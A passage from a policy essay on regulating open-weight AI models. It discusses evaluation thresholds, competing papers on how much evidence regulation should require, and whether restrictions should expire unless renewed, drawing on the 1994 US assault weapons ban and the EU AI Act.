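The government never completed this programme. The report came from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. Some of the collecting and evaluating continued, including CAISI's tests of models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. But the government does not appear to have published a threshold that connects such results to a decision. When the White House considered banning particular Chinese models in the summer of 2026, developers could not have known what score would get a model banned.

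The Manhattan Institute proposes letting leading American companies cooperate on security threats without breaking antitrust law. In exchange, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. A company would then have reason to want the evaluation finished, but also to want it to be easy, so the evaluators' independence would matter a great deal.

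Two papers from 2025 disagree about how high the standard of evidence should be. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, argues that scientific understanding should guide AI rules and that the rules should help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging developers to test models before release and disclose more about them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, accepts that evidence is indispensable but warns that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. It cites the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more evidence to delay regulation.

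The tobacco comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it is less helpful for judging whether the evidence on open weights is too thin. Studies of smoking had found large effects by the time the industry was disputing them, and no comparable studies of open weights exist. The papers also differ little in practice, since Casper and colleagues think regulation should first aim to make risks easier to identify and study. Both papers would support a duty to test and report. They differ more over what a government should do about a serious risk that remains uncertain after the tests.

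### Rules that expire

Evidence about the harm from open models can build up without a new law if someone keeps better records, but the effect of a restriction can't be studied until there is one. This is dependent learning again, but this time it supports the regulator's case for some action. If every country waits until restrictions are shown to work, none will produce the evidence they are waiting for.

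One option is a temporary restriction on releases that also requires hosts and developers to supply the data for an evaluation. It would end after a fixed period unless the legislature renewed it. Legislators can lift a restriction much more easily than a developer can recall weights, so trying the restriction risks less than trying a dangerous release. The rule would still have to be strict enough to have a measurable effect.

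The United States has restricted guns before knowing what the effect would be. A federal law of 1994 banned the manufacture of certain semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years, but let people keep and resell the weapons they already had. It also required the government to study the effects within 30 months. Roth and Koper, in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (1999), found the short-term effect on gun violence uncertain. They suggested several reasons: the old weapons and magazines were still available, buyers could get close substitutes, and criminals had seldom used the banned weapons before the ban. A restriction on one open-weight model would face all of these difficulties. Congress let the ban lapse in September 2004, although the evaluation had not shown that the ban had failed.

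When an evaluation is inconclusive, a rule with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters can make the case for keeping it, while a permanent rule with regular reviews stays in force unless its opponents can make the case for repeal. The EU's AI Act is permanent. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to report on its evaluation of the law by August 2029 and every four years after that, but the law stays in force whatever the Commission concludes.

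The length of the trial should depend on how long the evaluation needs. Detecting the 9% fall in the earlier example could take from 18 months to about six years of data before the rule starts, and the same amount after. A two-year rule could easily expire before anyone knew whether it had worked. A short rule also gives developers a reason to hold a model back until the rule expires, in which case the rule only delays the release.

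An expiry date therefore suits a rule against a harm that people can count, such as AI-made intimate images, if the period is long enough for the study. It works poorly for a rule against biological attacks, because there will probably be none with or without the rule. Requiring a measured fall in attacks for renewal would then amount to a decision to repeal the rule. Legislators could instead base renewal on observable evidence, such as whether modified models still help novices in laboratory trials and whether equivalent models are already available elsewhere.
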